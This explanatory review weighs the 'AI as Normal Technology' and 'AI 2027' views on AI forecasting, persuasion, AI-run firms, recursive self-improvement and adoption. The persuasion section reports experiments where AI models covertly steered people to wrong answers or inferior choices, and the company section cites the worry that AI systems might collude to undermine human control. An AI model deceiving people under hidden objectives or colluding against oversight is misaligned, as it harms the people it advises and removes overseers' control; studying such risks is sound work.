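An AI then came third in the spring cup. In July, Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in Astral Codex Ten. A bot won it on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, a Texan named Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

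The cup covers subjects close to those in the prediction. Its questions have included who would win the Nepali elections and whether the United States would attack Iran, and others have been about oil prices and disease outbreaks. But each season has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on the results. The human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and they compete against each other for points, while Narayanan and Kapoor had teams in mind. The entrants also use AI. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting start-up Preseen, notes that top human forecasters already use it for research and compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

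ForecastBench does include superforecasters. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI was statistically indistinguishable from them (p = 0.41 in a test of equal accuracy). The data could not show which was more accurate, which is weaker than showing that they were equally accurate. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first time a model had done so.

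The superforecasters, however, made their forecasts in 2024. The institute compares them with current AI through a statistical extrapolation, which it says becomes less reliable over time. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch points out that the newer models and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions. Hatch works for Good Judgment, which owns the Superforecasting trademark and so has a commercial reason to resist the comparison, but he is right about this. He wants a contest on the same questions at the same time, and says nobody has held one on geopolitics. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some of ForecastBench's market questions have little to do with world affairs, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

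The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecasts in the autumn of 2026, which should remove the worst of these problems. Until then, it is fair to assume rough parity on short-term questions with clear answers. That parity has already undermined one part of the argument, the idea that forecasting needs little computation. *Telling the Future* argues that AI's main advantage is doing a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. In the formula above, q depends on what a forecaster "can find out", and an AI can read and find out more than a human team can before a deadline.

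### How far above people an AI could get

AI matching humans would not settle the question, because we would also see that if humans were already near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong only if AI improved beyond human level. Alexander calls their prediction "a great test case" for this reason. He says he has found no decisive refutation of it, and in July 2026 he expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

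In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. He argues with Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study that found prediction markets only 3% better than simple statistical models on sport and 6% better on film takings. Reeves concludes that most of what remains is chance. Alexander replies that sports leagues are designed to be unpredictable. In Reeves's sports data, the prediction markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than the score from always answering 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13, so geopolitics leaves much more room for skill.

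He then estimates how much more. On a rough scale where the average person scores 0 and perfect foresight 100, he puts the best AI at 30, professional forecasters at 35 and the best human team at 40 to 50. He tries three analogies for AI's eventual lead:

| If AI improves on the best humans by as much as... | AI's maximum score | Its average forecast for an event that will happen, where a market says 50% |
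|---|---|---|
| prediction markets improved on simple statistics | 56 | 54% |
| the best forecasting team improved on ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| chess computers have improved on human champions | 85 | 62% |

Alexander says these are back-of-the-envelope figures, but they are useful because they come from someone who expects Narayanan and Kapoor to be wrong. Even a lead as large as AI's in chess would amount to 12 percentage points on an uncertain question. A hedge fund would find that meaningful. A government facing a hostile AI with the same advantage would still have reasonable foresight, although small advantages add up over thousands of decisions. Alexander also expects such an AI to be better at noticing which questions to ask and at designing policies, but forecasting scores don't measure either.

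Strategy also requires conditional forecasts, such as whether the enemy will attack *if* a general moves her troops. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions in about late 2025, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The experts Alexander consulted a year later thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows. Nobody can rerun a real war this way, so it will be difficult to establish that an AI is superhuman at planning one.

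Better forecasts also bring power only if somebody acts on them. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of an American-Chinese treaty to slow AI down, a cause his movement has put much of its money and effort into. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside their competence, and admitted that he had rejected their advice the first time it seriously challenged his worldview.

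### Persuasion

The strongest test of persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, AI and human persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

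| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

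The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the best of them could win £1,000. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders, and none was larger than the AI's. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

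The coaching is a small test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better tools will raise human performance. Debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could be due to chance. But the coaching came before the chats, so the experiment doesn't show how persuasive debaters could be if they consulted an AI during them.

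The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The AI won by giving people more facts in the time available, which did not require a deeper understanding of them. In text chat, as in chess, human limits on speed gave AI an advantage, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought was not true of forecasting. Much of this advantage might disappear in a meeting where everyone has to speak at the same pace.

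None of this required people to act against their own interest, since they gave nothing up by agreeing with a policy in a survey. The UK AI Security Institute's larger study of over 76,000 people, described in *How do AI models persuade?*, also measured political attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues later tested an action, donating to charity. AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Donors end up with less money, but people who give to a children's charity usually think it worthwhile and would say so the next day. The experiment therefore shows that AI can persuade people to give up money, but not that it can persuade them to act against their own interest, as a swindler's victim does by making a payment they regret once they learn the truth.

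Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the prediction in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. They recruited 1,242 people for a quiz that offered bonuses for correct answers. Most quiz takers chatted with a partner who, on some questions, was secretly trying to lead them to the wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded at this more often than human partners did, and so reduced people's earnings. The human partners could win a £10 bonus for persuading well, but they were ordinary participants, while the prediction is about trained people. The quiz takers also lost money because they believed something false, not because they knowingly chose to lose it.

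*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Sabour and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that people would choose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. The effect is large, but we can't tell from it whether a practised con artist would have done better.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, treats both predictions as already falsified or about to be. For persuasion, that goes beyond the evidence, because none of these experiments compared AI with trained manipulators at getting people to act against their own interests. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion may also miss much of what worries the other side. *AI 2027* imagines a superintelligence talking officials into cutting red tape. The officials need not act against their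 own interests. They only have to be convinced that cutting it is a good idea, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was best at changing opinions about policy. So the prediction could come true even if AI became far more influential than any person. Unlike survey participants, though, officials would have time, colleagues and perhaps their own AI to argue the other side.

### A company run by AI

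In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Cotra and Narayanan discussed a scenario close to one in which AI becomes better at strategy than any executive. Narayanan's answer is the best available evidence of what he would still dispute if he conceded that AI would become that good.

Cotra asked whether he would worry about an AI that could start and run a successful company. He wasn't convinced that such an ability was theoretically possible, because success in business means having an edge over competitors, and they could use copies of the same AI. Cotra agreed that the ability is relative, but thought it could still leave people in a very different position. Once every company takes advice from AI, an executive who ignores it will lose. People might end up as chief executives in name only, forced to let AI make all the decisions because every other company does.

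Narayanan replied that we are "definitely headed for that world", but that he was not sure it was a safety risk. He compared it to the internet, without which no company could compete today. As AI takes over some tasks, he expects jobs to shift towards the tasks it can't yet do, which will keep changing what it means to run a company. He expects these changes to be gradual but to lead, over decades, to a drastically different world. He also thinks it is too early to reason about companies run entirely by AI.

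*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Narayanan to accept that AI will make most of the decisions of an executive like Apple's Tim Cook, which is a lot to concede for someone who calls AI normal. The post questions whether the Industrial Revolution is still a big enough comparison. When machines replaced muscle, people could turn to work that used their brains, but it is much less clear what they would turn to if machines replaced those as well. The post also expresses a worry about having misread the view, which is understandable, because in this exchange "normal" describes the pace of change and the way to respond to it more than the size of the change.

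Narayanan's answer only partly shows that strategic capability is not the crux, because he conceded that executives would come to depend on AI in this way but didn't say when. If he came to expect it within five years, he would lose his reason for calm, which is that the change will be gradual. He told Cotra that a slow takeoff is core to his thinking. But his point about competitors would still hold, because it doesn't depend on when the change happens. Competition has already eroded one such advantage in forecasting. A founder of the start-up Preseen used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. When Alexander asked whether he could do it again, he said no, because he had already used his AI to make the easy money and other people with similar AIs had begun to compete for the rest.

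Cotra objects to relying on competition because AI systems with goals of their own might cooperate with each other to undermine human control. She had raised this concern earlier in the dialogue, when they were discussing whether AI could defend against AI. If the systems did cooperate, a thousand companies with a thousand AI strategists would offer no protection, however evenly matched the strategists were. Narayanan and Cotra could agree about how good those strategists are and still disagree about whether competition protects people, because that depends on whether the systems are aligned and, if they aren't, whether people could still control them.

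More of the dispute would be settled if the AI Futures Project gave way on this question instead. It accepts that controls from outside the model might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as it thinks "AI as Normal Technology" assumes. Strategic capability is therefore much closer to being a crux for the AI Futures Project than for Narayanan. Agreement on capability would still leave the timing open. Cotra thought the change might take only a few years, because AI companies could devote their best systems almost entirely to their own research, and the rest of the world would see little of it until the results arrived.

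## Whether AI can speed up its own development despite outside limits

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. AI 2027 forecasts that such a loop will take AI from superhuman coding to superintelligence in about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits outside the laboratory to constrain the loop, because AI can learn many skills only through real use, where mistakes can have serious consequences. By November 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, but very little evidence about whether the gains would carry over to other kinds of work.

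### The loop in "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate how quickly AI could speed up its own development if a company had a superhuman coder in March 2027. They divide AI progress into hardware, meaning the computing power ("compute") a company uses, and software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn compute into capable AI. They hold training compute fixed and ask how far software improvements alone could advance AI. Software improvements feed back into AI development faster than hardware improvements because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

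The AI 2027 takeoff forecast estimates how long human researchers would need for each step between milestones without AI's help. It then estimates a "progress multiplier", which is how much faster software improves when researchers use AI. If a company gets as much done in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5.

| Step | Time for humans alone (median) | Multiplier at start and end | Time with AI (median) |
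|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The four-year figure in the top row excludes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

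At a constant multiplier of 25, the 19 years of work in the middle row would take about nine months. But the AI keeps improving during those months, so the multiplier climbs towards 250 and the step takes less than four. If humans alone would need H years, and the multiplier grows exponentially with progress from m₁ to m₂, the time needed is:

(H / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

This gives 0.30 years for the middle row and 0.16 for the bottom row, the same as the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. Each step takes about five times as much work as the one before, so the loop speeds up only if the multiplier grows faster than the work.

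Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast is very uncertain. Even assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, their 80% interval for when superintelligence arrives runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Professional forecasters they consulted expected the middle step to take a year. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

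### Where the multipliers come from

A superhuman coder might make the coding part of research about 100 times faster, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think it would speed up research as a whole only fivefold. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results. Most of the gain would come from using compute better, by giving all of a company's chips to the most important project for a while, running smaller experiments, and catching bugs before they spoil a run.

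Kokotajlo and Lifland reach the multiplier of 25 by imagining that every researcher works 30 times faster. Each would then have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. An informal poll of six AI safety researchers, adjusted for the greater needs of the leading companies, suggests that this shortage would cut their pace to 22% of the full rate, so the speed-up is about 7. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies that by 3, and making them all as good as the company's best researcher multiplies it by 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland then apply a discount because copies of one AI share blind spots, and arrive at 26. Another reasonable-looking method, multiplying separate guesses for each source of speed-up, gave 417, which is 16 times as high, and they set it aside because it felt too high.

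The larger multipliers depend on research taste, which is skill at choosing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer implied that a company whose researchers all had the taste of its best one would progress 3.25 times as fast as a company where everyone had median taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher as two such jumps above the best human. Two jumps multiply the speed of progress by 3.25 squared, or about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

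This assumes that research taste matters as much above the human range as within it. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this by noting that returns don't seem to diminish near the top of the human range, much as Alexander argues about forecasting. But unlike forecasting accuracy, research taste has no known upper limit, so the evidence neither supports nor excludes a factor of 10.

### Compute, data and herding

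The standard objection to predictions of large speedups is Amdahl's law. If a share b of the work can't be sped up, the whole process can be at most 1/b times as fast. So if gathering data from people takes up a tenth of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, progress can be at most ten times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this holds only if researchers keep doing the same mixture of tasks. An AI that chose experiments twice as informative would double the pace, even if each experiment took as long as before. They also expect AI-generated data to replace much of the data from people. The reply is correct, but it makes the forecast depend even more on how well AI chooses experiments. If AI chose them only slightly better than the best humans do, waiting for results would limit the speed of the whole loop.

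Anthropic has already faced a mild version of this problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the bottleneck as Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more of the company's code. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. A company can relieve that bottleneck by letting AI review code, but it can't so easily avoid waiting for a large experiment to finish.

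Limited compute could also stall the loop in a way that the forecast doesn't model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites findings by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has so far helped mostly at large scale. New algorithms may need bigger training runs to be useful. If so, improving software on a fixed supply of chips would gradually stop producing gains. But the paper also offers another explanation, which is that companies looked for algorithms that exploit more compute because they knew they would have more each year. With fixed compute, they might look for different algorithms and find them.

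Even researchers sympathetic to the idea of an intelligence explosion disagree about diminishing returns. Tom Davidson, whose economic model Kokotajlo and Lifland adapt, defines r as the number of times the value of AI's research labour doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates imply an r of about 4. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later fell to 1.2, close to the threshold. Kokotajlo and Lifland think he gives too little weight to new algorithms that can do things older ones could not do with any amount of compute.

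Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason to doubt that AI can speed up its own development in the laboratory. In the passages of their essay that the AI Futures Project quotes, they note that the number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but researchers herd around popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and the transformer design has dominated for most of the last ten years. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans's study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If AI multiplied the number of papers, it might therefore entrench the existing approach.

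Alexander accepts that conformity could hold back AI research, as it could anything else, but thinks the field is moving very fast regardless. The forecast allows for a similar problem by applying a discount for copies that share blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the size of this discount a wild guess and put it anywhere from a few per cent to about three quarters of the speed-up. Conformity could therefore slow the loop considerably, but it would not stop it unless the dominant approach were a dead end.

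### Learning where mistakes are costly

All these obstacles arise inside AI companies, but the speed-limit argument concerns skills that Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can't learn there. They contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, an AI that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic testing, which produced better data, which improved the technology. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how much companies could expand testing in each round.

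The rounds can't grow quickly because it takes many miles of driving to show that a car is safe. If a self-driving car drives n miles without a crash, we can be 95% confident that its true crash rate is below about 3/n per mile. Showing that it crashes less than once in a million miles therefore takes about three million crash-free miles. Nobody should allow a car to drive that far among the public before there is some evidence that it is safe, so a company has to expand in rounds, using each round to justify the next.

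As an invented example, suppose each stage allows ten times as many miles as the one before and takes three years. Going from a thousand miles to a billion would then take six stages, or 18 years. A laboratory that analysed its data a hundred times faster would still spend nearly all of those years collecting it.

In their dialogue, Cotra and Narayanan agreed on how to state the argument. Narayanan thinks AI can learn to handle unusual cases, so programmers won't always have to write special rules for them, but he expects that it will often have to learn by doing real tasks in real organisations. He also distinguishes the harm errors do from the difficulty of collecting data. Users can check the reports that OpenAI's Deep Research tool writes before acting on them, so its mistakes do little harm, whereas a shopping agent spends the user's money. He thinks this explains why Deep Research was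 more useful. In April 2025, he had seen no sign that extra compute alone would make agents reliable.

The argument also applies beyond consumer products. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that new knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies "probably will not (and should not)" let AI developers scale up rapidly. A better algorithm would not give its developer permission to run these experiments, though it might reduce the number needed.

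### Data efficiency and transfer

This possibility is the core of Alexander's reply. Teenagers learn to drive within months, and a few can drive tolerably after at most 20 hours of practice, so no law of nature requires learning to drive to take two decades. He attributes the difference to data efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets from each example. He treats data efficiency as a parameter in a model of AI progress, one that will improve as AI gains compute, better algorithms and the ability to contribute to its own development. He sees no reason for it to stop at the human level, and he extends the argument to social knowledge. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a sufficiently data-efficient AI might learn a great deal about people from them.

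Teenagers do show that a learner can manage with little driving, but they start with sixteen years' experience of seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. They are therefore evidence for transfer from other activities as much as for efficient learning. A new driver is also only passable, and we set a higher standard for a machine that will drive millions of cars. A more data-efficient AI would need to make fewer mistakes to learn, but demonstrating that a rare kind of crash is rare would still take three million miles. So Alexander's answer could refute the claimed limit on how fast AI can learn while leaving a limit on how soon people have grounds to trust it, which affects adoption more than development.

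Cotra asks how far transfer could go. AI companies can generate almost unlimited practice in games, coding and simulated environments, and they can use AI in their own offices. After ten million attempts at video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work instead of ten million. In the driving example, a similar thousandfold reduction would remove three of the six stages and cut the wait to nine years. This would still be far slower than the process in "AI 2027", so that scenario requires even better transfer, or tasks where people tolerate errors more readily.

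She also suspects that unreliability has one or two general causes. AI in 2025 was worse than people at noticing its own errors and at learning from few examples. If it matched people at both, companies might not have to fix mistakes in each application separately. Narayanan replied that he thinks a long delay is most likely but "not logically required", and he accepted that strong transfer from games or simulations would be evidence against the speed limit.

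Neither of them knew of a good test for whether an AI has transferred a skill. A researcher would have to know that the AI wasn't trained on that skill, and companies don't disclose their training data. They discussed giving an AI only a phrasebook for a language absent from its training data and seeing whether it became fluent. Cotra knew of a similar study but found it unsatisfying because the outcome it measured wasn't really fluency.

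### A dispute about how capability is produced

Someone could agree with "AI 2027" that AI has no ceiling near the human level and still accept the speed limit, which slows progress without preventing it, as self-driving cars show. The disagreement is about what it takes to produce such abilities. If compute, clever algorithms and practice inside a laboratory are enough, a company can make most of the progress before outsiders notice. If years of real-world use are also necessary, an equally capable AI will arrive later and in public view, after many smaller failures.

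Cunningham and colleagues model this distinction by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the economy. The loop needs only narrow capabilities. An AI could keep improving at coding, mathematics and other work that a computer can check while progressing slowly at everything else, perhaps because data for other kinds of work remain scarce. They consider this lopsided acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

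The last step of the takeoff forecast crosses the same divide, as an AI that is vastly better than people at AI research becomes vastly better at everything. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this step is about half as big as the one from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, because many of the AI's research skills would transfer. If Narayanan is right that much learning has to happen through deployment, the speed limit would apply here, because nobody could complete the step inside a laboratory. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the step, from 2.4 to a million years of unaided human research, is wide enough to include something close to his view.

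### Would self-improvement prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong?

In the main text of their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that external limits on building and deploying powerful AI will prevent recursive self-improvement from leading to superintelligence. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

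The statements are compatible, because news can make a view less likely without overturning it. But the footnote matters, because Narayanan and Kapoor also think that recursive self-improvement is nowhere close and that more research problems remain unsolved than they had realised. If recursive self-improvement came soon, they would have misjudged how AI progress works, and their belief in external bottlenecks rests partly on the same judgment.

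How much they should change their minds depends on what "achieved" means. A METR note by Parker Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) lists several definitions. Some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI development. Others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or for AI that develops its successors with no human help. The weakest kind of feedback has existed for years and doesn't count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they wrote in April 2025 that AI development already relied heavily on AI.

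"AI as Normal Technology" expects the role of automation in AI development to increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees that there will be no such moment. His side also forecasts continuous growth, but he thinks continuous growth can still be dangerously steep. The two sides therefore differ over how steep the growth will be, which researchers can try to measure.

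### When the loop would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disputed term and define "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or compute. Whether it happens depends on three quantities multiplied together:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%. Capability is measured here with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses benchmark results to put models on a common scale. On past data, making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to the index, and 1% more research effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency. So if one index point made research 15% more productive, each 1% gain in efficiency would lead to another, and the loop would only just sustain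 itself.

The estimate of the actual effect uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI. The company's best model had gained about 16 index points since February 2025, when AI's effect on engineering was not clearly above zero. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point corresponds to a speedup of about 9%. At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to about another 0.6%. This feedback adds to progress, but it would fade if the number of people and the amount of compute stopped growing.

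Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and it could be too high or too low. Engineers probably overestimate their own speed-up, and faster engineering is only part of research, so the true figure may be below 9%. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the effect has been growing. If the first 12 points doubled the engineers' speed and the last 4 doubled it again, each of those last 4 would have added more than 17%, which is above the threshold. In its note, METR describes the calibration as very loose and says it can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

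Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee superintelligence, because the elasticities can fall again. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI can make it at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits further progress.

The pace of progress is also a poor guide to whether AI has crossed such a threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. In this model, AI can progress rapidly while the number is below 1, and the number can exceed 1 before progress visibly accelerates. A year of fast or slow progress therefore doesn't settle whether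 "AI 2027" is right.

### Evidence from inside the companies

METR's time horizon, the measure of task length that "AI 2027" extrapolated, has reached the limit of METR's current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2026 METR credited Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview with "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. The horizon had grown greatly since "AI 2027" came out, as that paper predicted, but researchers can't tell from a lower bound whether the growth is still speeding up. Anthropic also notes that public benchmarks don't show how much AI accelerates AI development, so researchers need data from inside the companies to measure that.

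In November 2026, METR published an 11-week assessment of Anthropic, based on confidential research, interviews and results from unreleased models. The Romanian news site Știrile ProTV reports in *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* that METR found the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. On those figures, without AI's contribution the models would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

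METR also found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle in the coming year, but it concluded that AI couldn't make extremely significant contributions to the key stages of model training entirely on its own. Salvaggio (2026) adds in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report just before selling shares to the public and redacted the evidence that METR considered most useful. This is still the strongest public evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but outsiders can't check the 80% figure. The acceleration may also be of the narrow kind, since it is in benchmark scores.

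In May 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code, as Salvaggio notes. That share doesn't measure how much faster development has become, and the overall pace may rise much less while people still have to review what Claude writes. Staff surveys are also an unreliable measure of speed-up. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR warned that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

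Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes an OpenAI report of 18 November. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which would account for part of the rise. Without help, agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 25% of assignments to write code for running finished models.

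Ideas still came mostly from people. The researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited humans with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released with the report, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited it with key insights. Others complained that agents lack research taste and produce poor work that needs close checking. One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long.

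Independent tests show the same weakness. In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra found a range of weaknesses in both taste and execution, according to Cunningham and colleagues, though they studied only four attempts at autonomous research. METR ran a more controlled test using a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve on a recent record, but made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. People had needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% speedup.

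*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. If the comparison holds, a company will see a burst of progress each time it gets a better agent, followed by a slowdown until the next one. Whether the bursts merge into continuous acceleration depends on how much the progress from each agent helps to build its successor.

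Some demonstrations that sound like recursive self-improvement don't test whether AI can speed up its own development. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model edited the numbers that store what it has learned and raised its score on maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session restarted from the original model, so no improvement helped to produce another. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that some systems have improved how they make later improvements, in limited settings, but that no study has established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

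This evidence fits the early part of the takeoff forecast better than the later part. AI increasingly carries out experiments that people have chosen, which is the job Kokotajlo and Lifland give to the superhuman coder. The multipliers of 25 and above require AI with better taste than the best researchers, and in late 2026 OpenAI's staff still found AI lacking in taste. None of these measurements bears directly on the speed limit, because they all concern work inside AI research, where data are plentiful and a failed experiment harms nobody.

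### The revised timelines

The AI Futures Project has lowered its own estimate of the early speed-up since "AI 2027". Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind "AI 2027" had. A significant part of the delay came from expecting AI to accelerate research less before it fully automates coding. METR's assessment of Anthropic came eleven months later, so it did not affect that revision. Evidence of a near-doubling of pace before full automation could shorten the forecast again.

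The revision gives the normal-technology side some support on dates but less on the mechanism, since a self-improvement loop that starts in 2031 could still run quickly. Toner and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that the existing evidence was insufficient to forecast automated AI research, and that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance. AI companies hold almost all the relevant data and decide for themselves what to publish.

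## How fast AI spreads, and which adopters matter

If an AI company manages to speed up its own research, it will have a more capable system, but most of the economy will change only as other people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. The AI Futures Project thinks a few early users could change the world long before everyone else catches up. The two sides also disagree about how fast people are adopting existing AI. Anyone can test what that AI can do, so people can investigate this part of the dispute without knowing how capable future AI will be.

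### From a method to a changed workplace

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their stages from the study of how innovations spread. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by one person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows. In slides presenting the framework, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and gives each of the resulting four stages its own measure and speed limits.

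| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps professionals | The "last mile" of development, and the gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
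| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Better methods make some products, such as translation software, almost trivial to build, but others still take a great deal of work. Social media companies use increasingly general models to recommend posts, but their engineers also write around a million lines of code for the business rules, the interface and the rest of the product. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers have to learn it sector by sector and sometimes office by office. Privacy rules and firms' reluctance to share data keep them from learning it everywhere at once.

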